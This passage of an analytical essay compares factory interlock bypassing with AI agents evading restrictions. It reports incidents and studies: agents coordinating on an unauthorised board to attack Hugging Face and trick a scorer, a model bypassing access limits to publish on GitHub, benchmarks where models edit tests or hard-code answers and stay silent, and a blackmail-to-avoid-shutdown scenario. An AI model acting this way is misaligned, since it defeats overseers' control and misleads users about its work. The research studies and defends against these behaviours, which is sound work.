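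The company presumably did not intend to make the model less honest, but its tests detected the problem. This is some evidence that designers can check an AI's tendencies even if they cannot check its goals.

A developer can test an AI agent more thoroughly than an inspector can check a workshop. The developer can record everything the agent does and put it in the same situation thousands of times. Some models also write out their reasoning as they work, and may state a plan to cheat before carrying it out. But a model may recognise a test and behave better during it, just as a worker may take the tape off an interlock switch when the inspector arrives.

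The reasoning is useful only while the model has no incentive to disguise it. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* reports that OpenAI recommends hiding this reasoning from the automatic graders that score a model during training. Otherwise, training could teach the model to leave out incriminating thoughts. Audi's Neckarsulm plant had a similar reason not to punish workers who reported a bypass, since punishment could have discouraged them from reporting.

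### The case for barriers that hold

If designers cannot be sure that they have removed an agent's motive to bypass a barrier, they need barriers that work even when the agent has that motive. This is the main argument against relying on the non-adversarial principle, and Yudkowsky concedes part of it by including a fallback. The dispute is about how much designers should rely on that fallback.

The risk of an escape is the chance that the agent has a motive to escape multiplied by the chance that an agent with that motive gets out. If these are 10% and 20%, the risk is 2%. Cutting either one to a tenth of its value reduces the risk to 0.2%, so this calculation gives no reason to prefer one approach over the other.

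One advantage of barriers is that people can test them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet or break through other limits, to see whether its containment holds. It is harder to check that an agent has no motive to escape, because an agent that behaves well may not have had a good opportunity yet.

As models become more capable, a motivated agent probably becomes more likely to get past a barrier, so a test in which the barrier held against this year's model is little evidence that it will hold against next year's. An agent that doesn't want to leave stays safe as it becomes more capable, provided that its goals don't change.

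These tests also conflict with the principle, since they deliberately run a search for ways out. Soares and colleagues consider any code that runs such a search dangerous, even if the designers expect it to fail. The defence of these tests is that people asked for the search and use its results to repair the barrier. Like an authorised bypass, such a test needs other protection while it runs. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI wants a safety analysis before it uses models from its most advanced training runs in such tests.

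OpenAI now asks for alignment, containment and monitoring together. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning on their most advanced models. Ideally this would be a safety case, a detailed, evidence-based argument about the risks, like those used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and admits that such a case will be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

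According to the Indian Express, the guidelines cover three kinds of protection:

- **Alignment training**, which OpenAI calls the first line of defence. Developers should avoid rewarding models for cheating, repair flawed training tasks, and track whether models recognise that somebody is testing them.
- **Containment**, meaning sandboxes and other limits that developers repeatedly attack to find the gaps.
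- **Monitoring**, with live alerts to a person on call and an automatic pause before a run does harm.

They also advise developers to adjust the graders to penalise models that try to exploit the test environment. If Soares and colleagues are right, such penalties may teach a model to cheat in ways the graders miss, which is one reason to use containment and monitoring as well.

OpenAI puts motive first here, as ISO and Yudkowsky do, but its practice during training is closer to the opposite. *Managing frontier AI risk* says that the company relies heavily on sandboxing and other security in the research phase because it cannot yet fully rely on alignment, and that it relies more on alignment later, when a model has wider access. This order is reasonable for an agent whose goals are still forming. It reverses the order for machines, because a lathe designer can find out what operators want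 before the first lathe leaves the factory.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing alone for highly capable models.

In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, which discusses another OpenAI model that had got round its restrictions, thezvi argues that monitoring is a good extra layer but not a lasting solution. If a model keeps trying to get round its restrictions to finish a task, and its developers only patch each route as they find it, the attempts will improve along with the model. The third row of the table of gains shows one case of this. But thezvi's argument doesn't include a way to remove the motive, a problem that Soares and colleagues could not solve even for a toy agent. Until somebody solves it, a company must either rely on barriers while it keeps training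 such models or pause.

### The people who run the safeguards

The operator findings apply most directly to staff at AI companies, who are also operators with deadlines. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's tighter security caused significant costs and delays to its research. Under its monitoring rules, staff must pause a model's activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The rule is cautious, but a false alarm that staff cannot explain in time stops work, and OpenAI wants monitors that miss very little, which usually produce more false alarms. Researchers who lose several days a month to such pauses will have a reason to exempt their own runs, as the Deepwater Horizon's crew had a reason to inhibit its gas detectors.

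OpenAI's guidelines include some protection against this. According to a Chinese news report, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* by 卜, a member of another team must write a report looking for flaws in the safety case, and the training team must answer it. Senior leaders, including a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each can veto the run. The senior leader responsible for the run also answers for its safety case in performance reviews.

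A veto for each reviewer is a stronger safeguard than the supervisor's key at Rotterdam, because a single reviewer with doubts can stop the run. However, the reviewers all work for the company that wants the model finished, and the guidelines are too new for anyone to know how often reviewers will use the veto. The guidelines would be more effective if OpenAI also recorded which alerts turned out to be false and which runs had exemption requests, much as a plant keeps a bypass log.

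## Tests that give a blocked AI agent a permitted way out

An AI agent that cannot finish its task within its restrictions is in a similar position to a lathe operator who cannot do a job with the door shut. If agents bypass restrictions for that reason, they should do it less often when they have an exit, a permitted way to stop and report the problem. Researchers have tested exits mostly on programming tasks. Many models cheated less with an exit, but some barely changed, and a plain written rule sometimes worked better.

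### Two incidents at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying to get past it. In one test, it was told to post its results only on Slack, but the benchmark's instructions were to publish them on GitHub. The model followed the benchmark's instructions, spent an hour looking for a way through the restrictions on outside access, found one, and published its results.

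The model was trying to complete the task, as most operators are when they block an interlock switch. But the work was still possible, because the model could have complied by posting on Slack.

OpenAI also found that its models remembered instructions less well in long runs, and that training them to remember kept them within their limits for longer. Some of the breaches may therefore have been closer to lapses than to violations, and a permitted way out does little for an agent that has forgotten the rule. In another run, though, the model told the user that it was bypassing an automatic check. OpenAI paused access to the model, then restored some access with a monitor that reviews the whole run and can interrupt it.

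The agents that attacked Hugging Face that month were taking ExploitGym, a hacking test in which each agent must break into a target program through one specified weakness. The test's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of the targets were unintentionally made impossible to break into that way. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents who began looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts to examine. About 1,200 agents exchanged ideas on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

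The investigators looked at why 100 agents joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 wanted access to the automatic scorer or information about it, 89 wanted solutions or the records of earlier attempts, and 21 wanted to help other agents. Many had several motives, but about 60 mainly wanted to understand the scorer or get its code so they could trick it into passing them.

The comparison with operators is weaker here. An operator who blocks a door switch usually still makes a real part, but these agents were trying to get a pass on tasks that many of them believed were impossible. They were more like an operator who forges the inspection record for a part he never made. Some also risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, so making stopping attractive to each agent might not have removed the motive.

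The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their permitted scope. One agent noted this and then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Operators give similar reasons for situational and routine violations.

Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered telling a person, and none of them did so. Some thought that reporting was not their task, and others saw no user they could notify but did not look for another route. A clearly marked way out might have helped these few, but we can't tell from the incident whether it would have helped the hundreds that never considered reporting.

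These findings about motive are provisional. The investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices and relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts. The same model ran about 5% of the agents in the incident. The investigators did not have time to closely check how it classified motives, and they warn that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about.

### Programming tests that nobody can honestly pass

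*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) makes existing programming problems impossible by changing their tests to contradict the written description. For example, the description might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test requires the function to classify 7 as not prime. An agent can pass only by violating the description, so the share of tasks it passes is its cheating rate.

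ImpossibleBench tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba's Qwen line on 103 short programming problems and 349 repairs to real software. Each task had one version with a wrong expected value and another with two tests that contradicted each other. The instructions were to stop and explain if a test was flawed, and not to change the tests. Even so, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the software repairs with one wrong value and 54% of those with contradictory tests. On the short problems with one wrong value, it cheated on 2.9%.

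In these runs, the system sent the agent back to the task after each failed submission until it reached a fixed number of turns. The agent had been told to stop but had no effective way to do so, like HSE's steel erector, who had a harness but nothing to fix it to. The researchers then let an agent that found an error in the task end the run at once by submitting a short phrase asking for human intervention.

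On software repairs with contradictory tests, a permitted way out reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and that of o3, another OpenAI model, from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated on about half of these tasks without the way out, improved much less. All the models did slightly worse on ordinary tasks when they had the way out, so some probably gave up on problems they could have solved.

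The effect on Opus 4.1 may have been weak because the model cheated mainly by editing the tests. In one case its solution contradicted the description, and it claimed that older software needed it. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether it had misunderstood the task or made up an excuse. An agent that believes it is correcting a faulty test has made a mistake, in HSE's sense, and sees nothing to report, so exits should work better on agents that know they are cheating.

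The researchers also tried restricting access to the tests. Hiding them cut cheating almost to zero, but the models did worse on ordinary tasks because they could no longer check their work. Read-only access preserved their performance and stopped them from editing the tests. This worked well for Opus 4.1, but other models could still write code that recognised the faulty test and returned the answer it required. Giving models a permitted way out worked better for those with several ways to cheat.

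The wording of the instructions mattered as much as the permitted way out. On short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 and o3 both cheated more than 85% of the time when told only to write a working function and not to change the tests. Under the strict instructions to stop and explain, GPT-5 cheated 1% of the time and o3 33%.

### An escalation channel in place of blackmail

Francesca Gomez tested a permitted way out on a more serious kind of misbehaviour. She drew on situational crime prevention, a branch of criminology that tries to change the circumstances in which people commit crimes rather than the people themselves. Companies use similar measures, such as whistleblowing lines, against employees and other insiders who might steal or sabotage.

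A 2025 study used a scenario devised by Anthropic, in which an AI agent at a company can avoid being shut down by using a compromising email to blackmail someone. The study added an escalation channel, which lets the agent raise its concern with someone else instead of acting on it. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (Gomez, 2026) reports that harmful actions across ten models fell from 38.73% of runs to 1.21%.

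That is a 32-fold reduction, but Anthropic calls its scenarios artificial and thinks it unlikely that any of them would happen exactly as written. The baseline may also be out of date. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reran the blackmail scenario and one about corporate espionage with four models, three times in each of two set-ups, and the models did not take the harmful action in any of the 48 responses. These models could use a tool to decline, and several did.

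Newer models may behave better, they may recognise a well-known test, or the rerun's wording may have made refusal easier. Whatever the reason, an exit can't reduce a rate that is already zero, so the scenario is no longer much use for testing whether exits work on such models. The rerun was small. None of its 24 responses to the blackmail scenario was harmful, but the true rate could still be as high as about 12%.

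### An escalation channel for faulty tests

Gomez then tested the idea on programming problems. This study is the closest to a factory trial of a redesigned guard. She used nine problems that had correct solutions, but whose checkers rejected some correct answers or relied on wrong data. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote in an expected answer instead of calculating it, or if it edited the test files.

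Eight models from five companies attempted each problem five times under each set of conditions. Some runs had a tool for reporting a fault to an independent authority, some had a written policy against cheating, some had both and some had neither. Gomez's percentages imply the following numbers of runs with cheating:

| Conditions | All eight models (360 runs) | Two Gemini models (90 runs) | Other six models (270 runs) |
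|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 85 (23.6%) | 36 (40%) | 49 (18%) |
| Reporting tool only | 54 (15.0%) | 30 (33%) | 24 (9%) |
| Policy only | 35 (9.7%) | 28 (31%) | 7 (3%) |
| Both | 19 (5.3%) | 19 (21%) | 0 |

Models given both measures solved at least as many problems and cost no more to run. The combination eliminated cheating on these nine problems for six of the models. The two Google models still cheated in about a fifth of their runs, mostly by editing test files. One of them, Gemini 3.5 Flash, cheated more often with the tool alone than with neither measure, though with 45 runs in each condition this could be chance.

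The policy reduced cheating more than the tool did. In the findings about machine operators, by contrast, adding a rule usually has little effect if the work stays the same. A written policy may have more effect on AI agents because developers train them to follow instructions. In a fifth condition that added only a short instruction not to cheat, the cheating rate was 16.9%, so the longer policy document was considerably more effective.

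The tool also came with the instruction that reporting a fault was "always preferable to gaming the tests". Gomez acknowledges that her design cannot separate the effect of offering the tool from the effect of advising the agent to use it.

She argues that the agents were redirected from cheating to reporting, because only two of the 154 runs with a report also involved cheating. Some may have been, but most of the reports probably came from runs in which the agent would not have cheated anyway. With the tool alone, agents filed about 59 reports, but there were only 31 fewer cases of cheating than with neither measure. With both the tool and the policy, they filed about 95 reports, but there were only 16 fewer cases than with the policy alone.

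Even without the tool, agents could have mentioned the fault in their submitted answers. Many knew about a problem and did not report it, like the pharmacist who kept quiet about a drug error. Agents raised a concern in their visible reasoning or code comments in 44% of all 1,800 runs, but in their submitted answers in only 12%.

Gomez began with 14 models and dropped six that cheated in less than 8% of runs, so 23.6% is not a typical rate for current models. She also counted an agent as cheating if it edited a test file, even when its solution was correct. This accounts for 70 of the 193 cases in the table, and some of those agents may have been repairing a checker that was broken. Nine problems are too few to show how well the remedy would work on other kinds of task.

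### Newer models and plain instructions

*Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) tested three newer Anthropic models on the short problems from ImpossibleBench. Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 39 of 180 impossible tasks (21.7%), Opus 5.5 on 5 of 180 (2.8%) and Haiku 5.5 on 2 of 120 (1.7%). These rates are not directly comparable with the 2025 figures because the agents had different tools and instructions.

Ghosh tested one-sentence additions to Sonnet's instructions on 60 tasks where it had cheated 22 times without them. Sonnet cheated eight times when told that an AI reviewer would read the transcript, six times when told that a person would review it, and six times when told only that the session was recorded. It cheated once when told not to write special cases for the tests. Its success on ordinary tasks stayed the same.

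None of these sentences gave the agent a permitted way out, so the results with escalation channels may have another explanation. A tool for reporting faults also implies that somebody is paying attention. An experiment could separate the two explanations by telling one group of agents that nobody will read their reports until much later.

In Ghosh's small pilot, Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, could end each task by declaring it done or not done. When its instructions included "If the tests cannot all pass, say so", it reported the failure in all 12 runs. Without that sentence, it claimed to be done in four of 12 runs, though it noted in its report that the tests were a problem. The sentence may not have caused the difference, because each condition had only 12 runs and half of the runs without the sentence also put the model under more pressure to finish.

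In the main experiments, when Ghosh asked for a final report, the agents admitted in all 55 cases of cheating that the code contained a special case. When nobody asked, Sonnet and Opus disclosed none of their 52 cheats. Asking for a report therefore gave the user accurate information after the cheating had happened.

An exit that appears only after several failures would have come too late in 16 of the 55 cases, because the agent wrote its special case before running any tests. A run of failures beforehand also did not distinguish cheats from honest attempts. ImpossibleBench had found slightly more cheating when agents could submit repeatedly, 38% against 33%, so repeated failure may still encourage some models to cheat.

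### Too few reports, or too many

An exit can fail because agents don't use it. Gomez cites a 2026 study by Luo and colleagues that gave 13 models tasks no agent could complete. Most of the models stopped in fewer than half of the cases where they should have. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) found that models differ greatly in how readily they hand a decision to a person, and that neither size nor design predicts the difference. Models made close to the best possible choices when they were given time to reason and told how bad a wrong decision would be. The tests in that paper used simple yes-or-no predictions, so an agent that has worked on a problem for hours may behave differently.

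Agents can also use a permitted way out too often. In Gomez's study, 153 of the 154 reports correctly identified a fault, but all nine problems with the reporting tool had one, so the study could not measure how often agents would report a fault in a sound problem. Suppose agents report 26% of faulty tasks, as they did with both the tool and the policy, and 1% of sound ones. If one task in 100 is faulty, only about a fifth of the reports will concern a real fault. Readers may then start to dismiss the reports, as Claude Code's users did with permission prompts.

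According to Gomez, OpenAI named "difficult tasks without a safe exit" as one of four patterns that contributed to the Hugging Face incident, and proposed rewarding agents during training for identifying a broken task and stopping safely. The reward has to be large enough to compete with cheating, but a large reward could also encourage agents to give up on hard tasks that are not broken.

In the earlier example, finishing a task is worth 10 to the agent and a bypass costs 1, so cheating on a broken task is worth 9. Let the exit be worth *V*, let *s* be the agent's estimate of its chance of solving the task honestly, and let *e* be the cost of trying. An agent that tries first can still use the exit if it fails, so trying is worthwhile only if

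$s(10 - V) > e$

Suppose trying a task reduces the agent's reward by 0.25. If the exit is worth 9.5, the agent prefers it to cheating, but it will try only tasks it thinks it has more than a 50% chance of solving. If the exit is worth 5, the agent will try anything with more than a 5% chance, but it will cheat on the broken tasks. The designer can avoid this trade-off by having someone check each report and giving the full reward only when the task is broken. Checking is difficult for a test like ExploitGym, where even the developers find it hard to tell which tasks are impossible.

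Agents may also abuse a permitted way out. Gomez's agents worked alone and had no reason to lie, but she cites Ye and Steinhardt (2026), who found that misaligned agents in a group filed false reports to eliminate competitors. In a plant, whoever approves a bypass can inspect the equipment first. A company that relies on agents' reports would need a similar way to check them.

### Whether the agent still has a reason to cheat

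Gomez did not retrain any model. The exits in these experiments changed only the agent's situation, much as a special operating mode changes the lathe but not what the operator wants. The six models that never cheated when they had both the tool and the policy had cheated in 18% of their runs without them, and would presumably do so again in a company that provided neither. Under the non-adversarial principle, this reduces the conflict between the agent and its safeguards only where someone has built an exit.

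A low cheating rate also doesn't show that the agent values stopping as much as finishing. In the previous section's example, an agent that valued being stopped slightly less than finishing bypassed the safeguard only when doing so was easy. A test with only difficult bypasses would not distinguish that agent from one that valued both equally. Researchers could check for this by making cheating easier, or success more valuable, while keeping the exit the same. If cheating returned, the exit would have left the agent with some motive to cheat.

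Agents might also behave differently because they recognise a test. Only one of 570 transcripts in Ghosh's runs without a notice contained a remark that the task looked like a test. But the records left out the models' private reasoning, where such a remark would be most likely to appear, and Sonnet and Opus mostly wrote no visible text. The agents that cheated were clearly not putting on good behaviour for the researchers, but the ones that used the exit are harder to interpret, because an agent that suspects a test has a good reason to choose the option the tester has plainly provided.
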